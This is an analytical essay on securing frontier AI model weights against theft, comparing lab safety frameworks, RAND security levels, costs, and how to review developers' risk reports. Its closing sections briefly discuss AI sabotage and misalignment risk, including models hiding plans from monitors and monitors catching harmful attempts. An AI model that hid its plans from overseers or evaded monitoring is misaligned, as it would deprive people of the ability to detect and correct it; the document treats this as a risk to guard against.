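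If a state service had a 50 per cent chance of stealing the model within a year, it would have a 5 per cent chance of doing so during those 27 days. This risk is a reason to secure the weights before starting a delay, but it doesn't make the delay a mistake, because releasing Astra with weaker filters wouldn't have reduced what a thief could do with the stolen weights.

### What four sets of rules require

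OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for security against "external and internal adversaries" without dividing them into classes. Models that reach its "High" threshold need security controls during development and protections against misuse, such as filters, before release. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

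The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is more specific about attackers because it uses RAND's scale. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that substantially help with weapons or hacking, and up to about SL4 for models that could automate AI research.

The other two sets of rules come from public authorities. The EU's Code of Practice, which includes a security commitment, is voluntary. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and binds the largest developers. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices fit both, while the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation.

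| Rules | Attackers named | Stage at which security applies | If security falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | External and internal adversaries | Development, from the High threshold upwards | At Critical, halt development until standards exist; no set response at High |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Those that the recommended RAND level should stop | Once a model reaches a critical capability level | May put release or further development on hold |
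| EU Code of Practice | Outsiders other than states, insiders, and any others the developer expects | The model's whole life, until the developer publishes or securely deletes the weights | Proceed with development, use or release only if the risk is acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | Internal or external parties | Storage of unreleased weights; internal use and release | No duty to stop; fines for breaking the developer's own published framework |

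The EU Code covers the longest period, though it exempts models weaker than one that can be downloaded. It requires developers to defend against a minimum set of attackers, which doesn't include states, and lets each developer choose which others to defend against. A company could therefore comply without claiming any protection against states, the attackers most likely to succeed, if it had a defensible reason not to expect them to attack.

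SB 53 is unusual in mentioning unreleased weights directly. It requires developers to explain how they protect these weights but sets no standard for that protection. Developers must report a theft as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, which may be long after anyone could have prepared for the harm. Anthropic's proposals to governments would require developers to report the theft itself within 15 days. The proposals would do less to stop a dangerous project. They suggest fines, bans on deployment and limits on models already in use, but none of these would clearly let an agency order a company to delete an exposed model it had never deployed.

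OpenAI's rule for Critical models is the firmest in the table, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, pointed out that the company hadn't yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, when Astra may already have reached it, OpenAI still described the update as future work and was continuing some of the model's development. A generous reading is that the new security requirements were the missing standard. On a stricter reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had published one.

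The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm this rigorously, announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and stay more protective than the other developer. The framework's example of when to test a model by training it further is one whose weights OpenAI intends to release. A planner who assumes the weights are already stolen would want that test for every dangerous model, because a thief can retrain the weights whether or not the developer meant to release them.

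Since the summer, OpenAI has moved more of its decisions to the training stage. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that structured safety documentation should come before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets safeguards for each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. These gates deal mainly with what a model might do. They would better suit planning as if weights were already stolen if each also included a judgment about who could steal the weights at that stage.

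### How Anthropic's commitment became a recommendation

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matched protections to capability thresholds. A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons needed the ASL-3 security standard, which was meant to stop most attackers other than states. A model that could dramatically speed up AI progress needed at least ASL-4, which would protect against states.

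If Anthropic couldn't meet the ASL-3 standard at once, it first had to look for interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. If those failed, it had to delete the weights. Meanwhile, it would pause training of any model at least as capable until the security was ready. Anthropic expected to rarely need the stronger restrictions.

According to a footnote, meeting the security standard was enough to continue training, even if the filters and other protections for customers weren't ready. This fits presumed exposure well, because a model's weights can be stolen during training, before it has any customers.

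The old policy's ASL-3 standard had gaps. It excluded states that specifically targeted Anthropic, on the grounds that further testing should confirm that such a model wouldn't meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. Version 2.2 also removed sophisticated insiders from the standard, eight days before Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. The company argued that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to make this happen. That is reasonable if the thief keeps the copy private, but a single leaked copy could give many people an unguarded model.

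Version 3, adopted in February 2026, replaced these commitments with plans for the company and moved the stronger measures, such as SL4, into its recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective-action problem. The total risk from AI depends on every leading developer, but the old policy bound only Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped to build safeguards while others went ahead without them, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. The world could then be less safe than if Anthropic had continued. Anthropic adds that this situation hasn't yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

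The argument has some merit when applied to theft. In the earlier example, five developers each had a 20 per cent chance of losing an equally dangerous model to the same state, which gave the state a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one. If one careful developer deletes its model, that chance falls only to 59 per cent.

But the argument also depends on nobody stealing the careful developer's work. If Anthropic stays at the frontier with security that a state can defeat, a thief could take the leading model and run it without Anthropic's safeguards. In that case, going ahead helps a less careful actor, which is what Anthropic wanted to avoid. The case for continuing is therefore weakest when a model is well ahead of its rivals and poorly protected.

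Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in some circumstances. If it has a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. This promise no longer applies if Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay as needed to match those measures. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. A planner shouldn't count a presumed theft as the loss of Anthropic's lead, because an assumption meant to increase caution would then cancel the firmest promise to delay.

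Critics object that this list omits the most likely situation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi describes it as one in which Anthropic has no significant lead over a strong competitor with worse safety measures. The blogger expects Anthropic to proceed in that case. The new policy has no gate that a model must pass before release, and thezvi worries that Anthropic may no longer be prepared to pause even if it wants to. Requiring a "strong argument" for safety doesn't help much if the company that wants to proceed also judges it.

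The critics are right that the new policy constrains Anthropic less. For theft by states, the change may matter most at the highest threshold. Anthropic has since conceded that no leading developer can stop the most sophisticated state attacks. If the old requirement had still applied when a model reached the threshold for dramatic acceleration, Anthropic would have had to find equivalent protection, restrict the model or break its promise. Version 3 dropped the requirement before Anthropic faced that choice. This may have been realistic, but it also removed a strong incentive to solve the security problem in time.

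Anthropic offers disclosure instead. It must explain in its risk reports why the benefits of its models justify their risks, and both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if the risks from other developers are a major reason for a decision to proceed. By August, thezvi had come to view the reports more favorably because Anthropic had volunteered a lot of new information in them, some of it alarming. The reports are useful to outsiders, but they don't make models harder to steal.

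### Releasing a model that a state may already have

Presumed exposure could become an argument for releasing a dangerous model sooner. If a state already has the model, letting defenders use it adds almost nothing to the danger from that state and may help defenders find the flaws the state would attack.

The argument is sound if the state is the only attacker considered. In the risk formula, an attacker who is certain to have the weights does the same harm whether or not the developer opens a service. The argument doesn't hold for other attackers, who don't have the model until the developer gives them some access to it.

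The table compares four choices for the flaw-finding model. It assumes that attackers could do a tenth as much harm with a service limited to vetted defenders as with a public one. The percentages show how much defenders' repairs would have to reduce total harm for each kind of release to be no worse than keeping the model internal.

| Choice | Risk with estimated chances of theft | Reduction needed | Risk under presumed exposure | Reduction needed |
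|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model inside | 27 | – | 40 | – |
| Give access to vetted defenders | 27.7 | 2% | 40.5 | 1% |
| Open a guarded service to the public | 33.7 | 20% | 45 | 11% |
| Publish the weights | 200 | 87% | 200 | 80% |

Vetted access needs only a small benefit to be worthwhile, which supports projects like Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's plan for Astra. OpenAI first limited the model's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. A public service is harder to justify on these grounds. In the earlier example of a bank with 100 flaws, fixing 60 of them reduced the thief's chance of getting in by about 12 per cent. That would barely be enough under presumed exposure, and not enough with the estimated chances. (The table leaves out the ordinary benefits of a release, which are often the main reason for one.)

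Publishing the weights would leave the harm done by the state at 40 under the rule but add 160 from everyone else. No plausible amount of repair would offset that, at least until other downloadable models could do the same things.

Presuming that the state has already stolen the model also makes every kind of release look safer than it would under the estimated probability of theft, because a state that already has the model has nothing left to gain. If the state doesn't have it, it could gain something from the service and a great deal from published weights. Presuming theft is a cautious way to choose protections but not to justify a release, so a developer that cites theft as a reason to release should have positive evidence that it happened.

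Such evidence would make speed more valuable. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", in which defenders can use advanced AI to repair weaknesses before the same abilities become widely available to attackers. That window has already closed against a state that has stolen the model, and each week of delay gives that state another week to search for weaknesses while defenders lack an equally capable model. But defenders need to be ready to act when the model is released, because a state that learns of the release may use the weaknesses it has found before anyone can repair them.

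Vetted access can also leak. The Next Web reports that the contractors who gained unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April could use it without the filters that block biological questions. Each partner should therefore get only the abilities it needs, through a service that the developer controls, not a copy of the weights. The case for wider access is much weaker for biology. Researchers may find a vaccine with the model's help, but they can't distribute it as quickly as a software update, so the reduction in harm comes late, if at all.

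### Options when security falls short

A developer whose security won't stop a plausible and dangerous attacker can choose not to train the model. This is the only option that leaves nothing to steal, but the developer must decide based on forecasts, before tests can show whether the model is dangerous. The choice is easiest to justify when the expected abilities are extreme and no competitor is close to them. If several competitors are about to train similar models, abstaining may do little to reduce the chance that a thief gets one.

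A developer gives up less by delaying training if security improvements are already under way. Suppose it needs six months to cut the chance that a state steals its weights from 50 to 5 per cent a year. If it trains now, the state has about a 31 per cent chance of stealing the weights in their first year, with most of that risk in the first six months. If it trains after the improvement, the chance is 5 per cent. Training now and delaying only the release would leave the chance at about 31 per cent.

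A developer that has already trained a model can keep fewer copies of its weights. It could hold them on one isolated network, as Anthropic's old policy suggested, and stop running the model at sites that don't meet the standard. Attackers then have fewer places to try, and fewer people have access to the weights. But research slows down because the model can use only the computers on that network, and a determined state can concentrate on the one remaining site.

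Deleting the weights goes further, but it can't undo an earlier theft. If the model has already existed for six months at the higher risk, there is a 29 per cent chance that the state has it, and deletion only stops that chance from rising. The developer would also have to find every backup, checkpoint and retrained version. Keeping one sealed copy offline could be worth the small risk, because without it the developer would have no way to test what a thief could do. Switching a model off does less than deleting it, because the weights can still be stolen if they remain in storage. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model that played a key role in the Hugging Face break-in.

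Restricting internal use suits a developer that mainly fears insiders or the model's behaviour. The developer might let a small team use the model for safety research and software repairs, but not for everyday coding or unsupervised work. Fewer people and agents could then reach the weights, but the restriction would not hinder an outsider who can break into the storage system.

The remaining option is to proceed and publicly acknowledge the risk of theft. A developer may reasonably decide that the benefits are worth the risk, or that stopping while others continue would achieve too little. It should then name the attackers it can't stop, describe in general terms what they could do with the model, and tell governments early enough for likely targets to prepare. It should also say what would change its decision, such as evidence of an attempted theft or a new model that only it possesses.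 Otherwise the announcement commits the developer to very little, and it could make the same one for every model.

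## Deciding how much to invest in security levels

A developer that goes ahead with a model it can't fully protect can still pay to make theft less likely. Under presumed exposure, the value of moving up a security level is the harm that the newly stopped attackers would have done with stolen weights, minus the harm they can still do as customers.

### What SL4 is worth in the running example

The developer of the flaw-finding model has SL3 security, and a state has a 50 per cent chance of stealing the weights in a year. The state would do 40 units of harm with the stolen weights and 4 units as a customer. If SL4 cuts the chance of theft to 10 per cent, the state's expected harm falls from 22 units a year to 7.6, a reduction of 14.4.

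Under presumed exposure, planners assume that the state has the weights at SL3 and doesn't have them at SL4. The harm from the state falls from 40 units to 4, so the same upgrade saves 36. Of the extra 21.6 units, 18 come from presuming the theft at SL3 and 3.6 from ignoring the 10 per cent risk that remains at SL4.

Both savings rise if a state that has the weights might lose control of its copy. The table uses the earlier 10 per cent chance of such a leak and converts the units into money at an invented rate of $10 million per unit.

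| Calculation | Units saved per year | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chances of theft | 14.4 | $144 million |
| Estimated chances, with leaks | 20.3 | $203 million |
| Presumed exposure | 36 | $360 million |
| Presumed exposure, with leaks | 51.5 | $515 million |

If SL4 cost an extra $200 million a year, it would be too expensive on the first line, barely worth buying on the second and clearly worth buying on the other two. A developer could therefore decide for or against SL4 without disputing any facts about its security.

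All four figures leave out the benefit of stopping more criminals, which SL4 should do because it includes everything in SL3 and more. Cutting the crime syndicates' chance of theft from 10 to 2 per cent would save another 4.6 units. The rule excludes this saving because it already treats syndicates as stopped.

### No credit for stopping short of a level

Suppose the developer had started with worse security and a 90 per cent chance of theft by the state. Cutting that to 50 per cent would save 14.4 units, as much as cutting 50 to 10, because each percentage point is worth 0.36 units. But the yes-or-no rule would count this improvement as saving nothing, since it treats the weights as exposed both before and after. Under that rule, a manager who could afford the improvement but not SL4 would have no reason to spend anything.

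RAND's scale doesn't justify such a sharp step. Its attacker classes mark "thresholds along a continuum of capabilities", so many real attackers fall between them. Security that stops only the weaker attackers in a class is therefore still useful.

The flaw matters most at the highest security levels. For a model that could automate AI research, the most important attacker is a state's top-priority operation. Only SL5 would stop the weights from being treated as stolen, so a developer at SL3 would get no credit even for reaching SL4. It might conclude that any security it can afford is pointless. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a group preparing for SL5, took the opposite view in her talk *Security*. She thought companies could certainly make attacks much more expensive, even though reaching SL5 in time would be hard.

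All-or-nothing credit has some merit, though, because a half-finished security programme can easily be worth much less than half of a finished one. RAND points out that more spending against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere, and a single forgotten copy of the weights can undo the other protections. If a state has five independent routes to the weights, each with an even chance of success, it has a 97 per cent chance of stealing them. Closing the first route lowers that only to 94 per cent, while closing the last lowers it from 50 per cent to zero. In the example, the first closure saves about 1 unit and the last saves 18.

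### Ways to give partial credit

The simplest fix is to use estimated probabilities of theft to set the security budget, and keep the presumption of theft for the safety analysis. Each improvement is then credited in proportion to how much it lowers the overall chance of theft. The estimates need evidence, such as trial attacks by the same outside team before and after the improvement.

Another option is to lower the presumption in stages. The weights could count as certainly stolen until outsiders confirm a first set of security improvements, as 50 per cent likely to be stolen after that, and as safe once the developer demonstrates SL4.

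| Method | Credit for cutting 90% to 50% | Credit for cutting 50% to 10% | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no rule | 0 | 36 | Discourages partial improvements |
| Estimated probabilities | 14.4 | 14.4 | The developer can choose convenient estimates |
| Presumption lowered in stages | 18 | 18 | Someone has to choose the stages, and may choose badly |

Neither method counts the value of delaying a theft that will happen anyway. In the earlier example, open-weight models match the flaw-finding model 6.5 months after release. If the state would steal the model at two months, and better security would delay the theft to 6.5 months, the state still gets the weights, but the delay removes its whole lead of 4.5 months. At 36 units a year, that is worth 13.5 units.

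The longer a model is going to stay ahead, the smaller the share of its value that a given delay protects. If the lead would last three years, delaying theft by 4.5 months protects only an eighth of it. A planner who counts delay as a benefit should therefore say how long the model is likely to stay ahead.

For most budgets, estimating probabilities is probably the best of these methods, with delaying theft counted as a benefit where a model will soon be overtaken. The staged presumption suits a regulator better, because a regulator can more easily check whether a developer has passed a stage than whether 50 per cent was the right estimate.

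### What SL4 and SL5 require

RAND's 2024 benchmark calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL4, a developer keeps stored weights on isolated systems and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. The developer also uses confidential computing and, at the most critical points, no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware. The security team must be free to refuse compromises that other departments want.

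SL5 adds a network with no connection to the outside world, supervised access for everyone, and strict limits on who may supply hardware and software. If an important system fails, staff can't plug in an outside device to find the fault, even if the system stays down longer.

The most detailed account of SL5 is a draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that Thiergart co-leads and that works with security staff from AI companies and government. The draft divides the isolated network into two parts. The weights stay in small enclaves, each inside a single building, where only tested and approved code can run. Researchers and AI agents run their experiments outside the enclaves but still on the isolated network.

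A physical limit on the enclave's connection is meant to keep the weights inside even if other defences fail. Staff would have to carry larger amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted storage devices. This could rule out training one model across several distant sites, or at least force developers to do it very differently.

Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect data designed to corrupt a model. Their first draft is also limited mainly to the measures that take longest to prepare.

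Experts disagree about how much protection the upper levels would provide. Some of those RAND consulted thought its SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, which would make SL4 largely unnecessary. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation, in which case SL5 would largely fail. Any estimate of the value of SL4 or SL5 should therefore include a wide range.

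### Whether SL5 is possible yet

In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. But RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes facilities that developers could build now, with proven technology, to run trained models at SL5. These facilities would have limited connections, fixed software and tightly restricted entry, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

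An SL5 facility used only for running models wouldn't protect them during training, so weights trained at SL3 would still count as exposed after being moved there. Such a facility is most useful as a step towards one where developers can also train models.

### What is known about cost and lead time

There seems to be no good public estimate of what SL4 would cost a leading developer. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would need tens of billions of dollars in funding. Nevo, who also worked on RAND's 2024 study, envisions facilities that the government owns and runs with private partners.

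This estimate is for building whole data centres, so the extra cost of security could be much smaller. AI companies already plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly on data centres, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the think tank IAPS. The study also found that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only option. Every large data centre that a company finishes without the security features needed for SL5 therefore makes a later move to that level more expensive.

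Security work may cost more through delay than through construction. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a typical 100-megawatt US data centre a year late would cost more than $500 million over its lifetime, or over 5 per cent of its value. The estimate isn't about security, but it roughly indicates what a delay caused by security work could cost. Responding to a break-in can be costly too. The US think tank FAI notes that companies have to weigh containment against the computing time they lose.

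Some measures have little effect on speed. In its own test, the chip maker NVIDIA found that confidential computing barely slowed an open-weight model called Qwen 3.5. NVIDIA sells the hardware, and it tested only running the model, not training one, but the result suggests that this part of SL4 needn't be a heavy burden.

The larger drawback of high security is probably that it hinders people's work. Thiergart argued in 2025 that separating information as strictly as secret US government programmes do would make AI research prohibitively slow. Many technical staff aren't US citizens, government clearances take too long, and few engineers want to move to a remote data centre. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people authorised to access the weights to a few dozen at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

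More spending can't speed up all of the work. Thiergart and colleagues warn that chip makers need years to develop new security features, so AI developers have to ask for them while a chip is still being designed. The Task Force aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029.

An upgrade that takes two years would therefore finish too late to help with the flaw-finding model, which open-weight models will match in about half a year. The upgrade's value depends on the models the developer has when it is finished. If those models are more dangerous, an estimate based on the current model will be too low.

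### Buying the option of SL5

The Task Force wants companies to be ready to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but doesn't expect them to operate at that level immediately. Nevo recommends a similar approach for the US government, because developing the tools needn't slow AI research until someone decides to use them.

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a developer will need SL5 for a future series of models, and that SL5 would then save 40 units a year. Preparation would cut the time needed to switch from three years to six months. If SL5 is needed, having it 2.5 years sooner saves 100 units. Preparation is therefore worth up to 30 units in advance, even though the developer will probably never need SL5.

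If the danger lasted only one year, preparation would provide six months of protection and the option would be worth 6 units. The case for preparing early therefore depends on expecting a series of dangerous models. The developer also has to begin the switch at least six months before it trains the first of them.

### How much developers should spend

Google DeepMind and Anthropic recommend roughly SL4 for models that can automate AI research. There is a serious case that this is much too low, because a theft would cut the developer's lead and leave it less time for safety work, and no developer can reach SL5 at the last moment. On this view, companies should start now on the slowest tasks, such as buildings and chips, and postpone work that AI may soon speed up, such as checking software.

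This argument is stronger for the long-lead work than for running everything at SL5 today. Current models may not justify the cost, and a company that isolated all its systems early would find it harder to compete. But a company could at least say what security it would adopt if its competitors did the same. Outsiders would then know how much competition had lowered the company's security.

A company can limit the cost by starting with its riskiest unreleased models, for which *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes its OC4 minimum. The company would first need a complete list of its internal models, including versions that don't refuse requests and versions that researchers have trained to misbehave. The essay also urges companies to ask staff how stricter security would affect their work, and to try it on the riskiest models before extending it to others.

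The narrower scope should make the upgrade cheaper, but it also leaves the public model easier to steal. Suppose the state would do 60 units of harm with the internal model and 40 with the public one, and that the two thefts are independent. Moving only the internal model from SL3 to SL4 would reduce expected harm by 15.2 units, compared with 28.2 for moving both. If the narrow upgrade costs less than half as much, it is a good first step. The narrow upgrade would work less well for a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which staff use heavily, because stricter security would disrupt much of the company's work.

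Companies reasonably object to paying for all this alone. Nevo describes a race to the bottom, in which a company that invests heavily in security falls behind competitors that don't. If SL4 slowed a developer's research by a tenth, the developer would lose 1.2 months of progress in a year, so one with a one-month lead would lose first place.

But theft can also erase a company's lead. If a developer is six months ahead of a state-backed rival and has a 50 per cent chance of losing that lead through theft, its expected loss is three months. SL4 would cut the expected loss to 0.6 months, saving 2.4 months, but would itself use up 1.2 months of the lead. The upgrade would therefore help the developer stay ahead of that rival but set it back against a domestic competitor that wouldn't steal the model. American companies probably worry more about one another from week to week.

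Companies also don't bear most of the harm. If only a tenth of it fell on the developer in the running example, SL4 would be worth about $20 million a year to the company and $203 million to everyone. No company would voluntarily pay $200 million for SL4 unless it cared about the harm to others.

This gap is the best argument for making the spending compulsory. According to Mehta, former US deputy national security adviser Anne Neuberger said after the December 2026 reports on OpenAI's and Anthropic's security that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen called for more government involvement, including access to specialised expertise. She said the labs need isolated systems, stronger supply-chain controls and tighter limits on employee access, all of which could slow development.

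A mandate would answer much of the companies' objection, because if every American developer lost 1.2 months, none would fall behind another. Foreign developers could narrow the gap, although they would also find it harder to steal the leading models.

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared four ways for the US to raise security, drawing on interviews and seven existing US schemes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They judged that government-enforced standards would achieve the most security and the best compliance but burden companies most. Industry-run certification would burden companies less and probably be weaker. Self-regulation with voluntary government help would improve security only in some areas. These are expert judgements, not measurements, but they fit the incentives in the example.

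Governments could also pay part of the cost. Thiergart suggested offering cheaper power or exemptions from building rules to companies that reach a given security level. Like a mandate, such rewards would require a standard and someone to check that companies meet it.

The official standards are unfinished. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) is a NIST draft, with comments due by late September. The agenda of a July workshop at NIST (2026) included talks on an SL3 standard from RAND, the Task Force's SL5 standard and a framework from CAISI, the government's AI centre. A law could require progress towards these standards now, but fixing the details of SL5 in law would be risky while its designers still disagree about them.

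### Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets security goals with deadlines, which show how one company sets its priorities. Its main security goal, "Leveling up across the board", is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of important improvements by 1 July 2027. In October the company added the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms, because it is building more data centres of its own.

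Another goal, due on 1 January 2027, is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats, including worrying behaviour by staff or by AI systems. This could make some thefts harder and others easier to notice.

The more ambitious projects have made mixed progress this year. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that in April the company began a small-scale trial of doing its normal work under extreme security. The first phase, an inventory of what it would need and an early estimate of costs and timelines, was due on 15 May. Ten days before that deadline, Anthropic postponed it to 30 September so that staff could work on the broader improvements. Anthropic also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

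By October, Anthropic considered the goal broadly achieved. It had built prototypes to measure how much productivity it would lose, studied the systems that would take longest to change, and begun using some of the controls. It planned to run models in isolated environments soon, but had done little on the matching physical security. The roadmap doesn't include the size of the productivity loss, the figure other companies would most like to know.

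A second project checks that an answer came from a particular set of weights. The prototype runs on Anthropic's live systems and has caught one rare, harmless error. It could reveal that someone had altered a model, but it wouldn't stop anyone from copying one. Anthropic also finished, three months early, an automated system that tests its biological weapons filters by attacking them. The system matched or beat the best entry from outside testers in all 24 comparisons. It helps make customers' access safer, but it does nothing about a stolen copy.

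The postponement from May to September shows a trade-off. RAND generally advises developers to complete one level before investing heavily in the next, which supports Anthropic's decision to put broad improvements first. But it also advises those that need several levels within a few years to start the slowest parts early. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, months before its main security goal is due. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but a model trained in the meantime would rely on whatever security was ready.

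None of the security goals in Anthropic's public roadmap specifies a RAND security level or a class of attacker to stop. Under the yes-or-no rule, work toward these goals doesn't count as protection against states until Anthropic can demonstrate SL4. If Anthropic used estimated probabilities instead, the work could count for a lot, but Anthropic would have to estimate how much each improvement lowers a state's chance of stealing the weights.

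## Checking whether a developer's risk report counts theft

Anthropic's roadmap describes what the company plans to secure. In its risk reports, the company rates how dangerous its models are now. A rating of "low" may not cover every attacker, though a reader may assume it does. In the running example, state services accounted for 22 of the flaw-finding model's 33.7 units of risk. A developer that put states out of scope and didn't mention them again could report 11.7 units, about a third of the total, without writing anything false.

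### Questions for a reviewer

Five questions should catch most omissions of this kind:

- Which attackers does the developer put out of scope for its security?
- Does the risk rating include the harm those attackers could do?
- If the developer claims that risk is low, is the reason something the model can't do, or a safeguard that a thief would remove?
- Does the rating cover models that only the developer's own staff use?
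- Who checked the claims about security, and what were they able to see?

The answers may be far apart in the report. Anthropic's August 2026 report is 186 pages long, and the list of excluded attackers is in an appendix. Often the report won't state an answer. In that case, a reviewer should read the rating as covering only the attackers in scope, because the burden of proof is on the developer.

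A reader can separate limits on the model from safeguards by checking whether each claim would still be true if a thief ran the model on their own computer. "The model can't replace a research team" would still be true, at least until the thief trained the model further, but "Our filters block such requests" would not. Some claims combine the two, such as "The model can't hide its plans from our monitors," which describes a limit on the model that reduces risk only while somebody is monitoring.

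### The February ratings

The table lists the four threats that Anthropic rated in both reports.

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 | Main support in February | Does the support survive theft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research | Very low | Low | The model was far from able to do all the work | Mostly |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low | Filters, searches for jailbreaks, customer vetting, controls against theft | No |
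| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty | The model couldn't help well-resourced groups | Mostly, unless further training adds the ability |
| Sabotage by AI systems | Very low but not negligible | Low | No sign of dangerous goals; monitoring and security | Partly |

The February rating for automated research would hold up best after a theft. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could handle long software tasks but was far from fully automating research, and a thief would get a model with the same limits. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objects that the argument overlooks a large speed-up in AI research before full automation. The objection is even stronger for a stolen model, because a rival that is behind can benefit from a speed-up without full automation. METR did not object to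 how Anthropic presented its evidence.

The rating for known weapons relied on protections that do not come with stolen weights. It also covered two models on different grounds. Opus 4.6 had extensive knowledge of biology and chemistry and the stronger protections. Claude Sonnet 4 was noticeably weaker in these fields, and its listed protections were mainly refusal training and channels for reporting flaws. Theft of Opus 4.6 would therefore change the estimate more than theft of Sonnet 4, so a reviewer should ask for a separate rating of each.

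Theft appears once in the February summary table, among the things that Anthropic's controls are meant to prevent. Anthropic took a similar approach in 2025, when it listed theft of its weights as one of several ways to get lasting help from a model and considered them all "unlikely in light of our safeguards". That is reasonable for attackers whom the safeguards can stop, but it leaves open the risk from a state service, which the company's security standard wasn't designed to stop.

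For sabotage, Anthropic combined evidence about the model with evidence about its own monitoring. It also said serious harm would be "highly plausible" if models routinely did important technical work with very little human oversight, though the likelihood would also depend on the models' goals and on how closely people monitored them. A thief could easily create those conditions, so the February rating is a poor guide to what a stolen copy might do.

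### What changed in August

By August, Anthropic had less evidence that its models were too limited to automate research. thezvi describes a test of whether models can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent. Model 2 is still well below that, and anyone who stole it would have a model with the same limitations.

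But Anthropic believes AI has made its own research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web. If a stolen model made a rival's research 1.5 times as fast, the rival could do a year's work in eight months. A reviewer should therefore ask how much a thief could gain from a model below the threshold.

The two reports also show why a reviewer should note which version of a report a rating comes from. The February report rated automated research "very low", but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, by a security commentator, describes the rating as staying at "low". The difference may be because METR, in its review, allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the February report.

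For new chemical and biological weapons, the rating stayed the same but the reasons for it changed. In February, Anthropic judged that its best model couldn't yet help already well-resourced groups. In August, it accepted that its models may significantly help the relevant attackers, but concluded that they didn't meet its threshold. It had revised that threshold in May, from models that could "significantly help" to models that can substitute for scarce human experts. Anthropic (2026) explains in its policy's change log that the revision better tracks the threat it is concerned about. That may be right, but a reader who compared only the two ratings wouldn't see that Anthropic had lost a reason that also applied to stolen copies.

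Part of the remaining argument is that a catastrophe would take several unlikely steps. Thezvi reports that Anthropic put the chance that a given group attempts such a weapon at 1 to 10 per cent, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10 per cent, and the chance that the group then uses the weapon, or lets it escape, at 5 to 20 per cent per decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. For ten such groups, the combined chance would match the overall estimates that thezvi cites, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade.

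Theft would mainly change the chance that an attempt succeeds. At the high end, if a stolen model doubled that chance for one group in ten, the total would rise from 2 to 2.2 per cent per decade, or to 4 per cent if copies spread to all ten groups. A reviewer should check whether the published range allows for either case. thezvi thinks several of the inputs are too low even without accounting for theft.

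Anthropic's August argument about sabotage depends more on where the model runs. *making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains that the argument relies partly on Anthropic's monitors catching at least one of a model's many harmful attempts, and those monitors wouldn't be running on a thief's machines. Anthropic also argues that outsiders use the model less than it does, and more cautiously, but a state running thousands of unsupervised copies might use it at least as much and no more cautiously.

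Anthropic treats misalignment that someone creates on purpose as a separate, low risk, because that person would have to get past Anthropic's monitoring and few people would want to cause a catastrophe. Only the second reason applies to thieves, and thezvi objects to it because someone might plant a flaw for a limited purpose and accidentally cause much worse harm.

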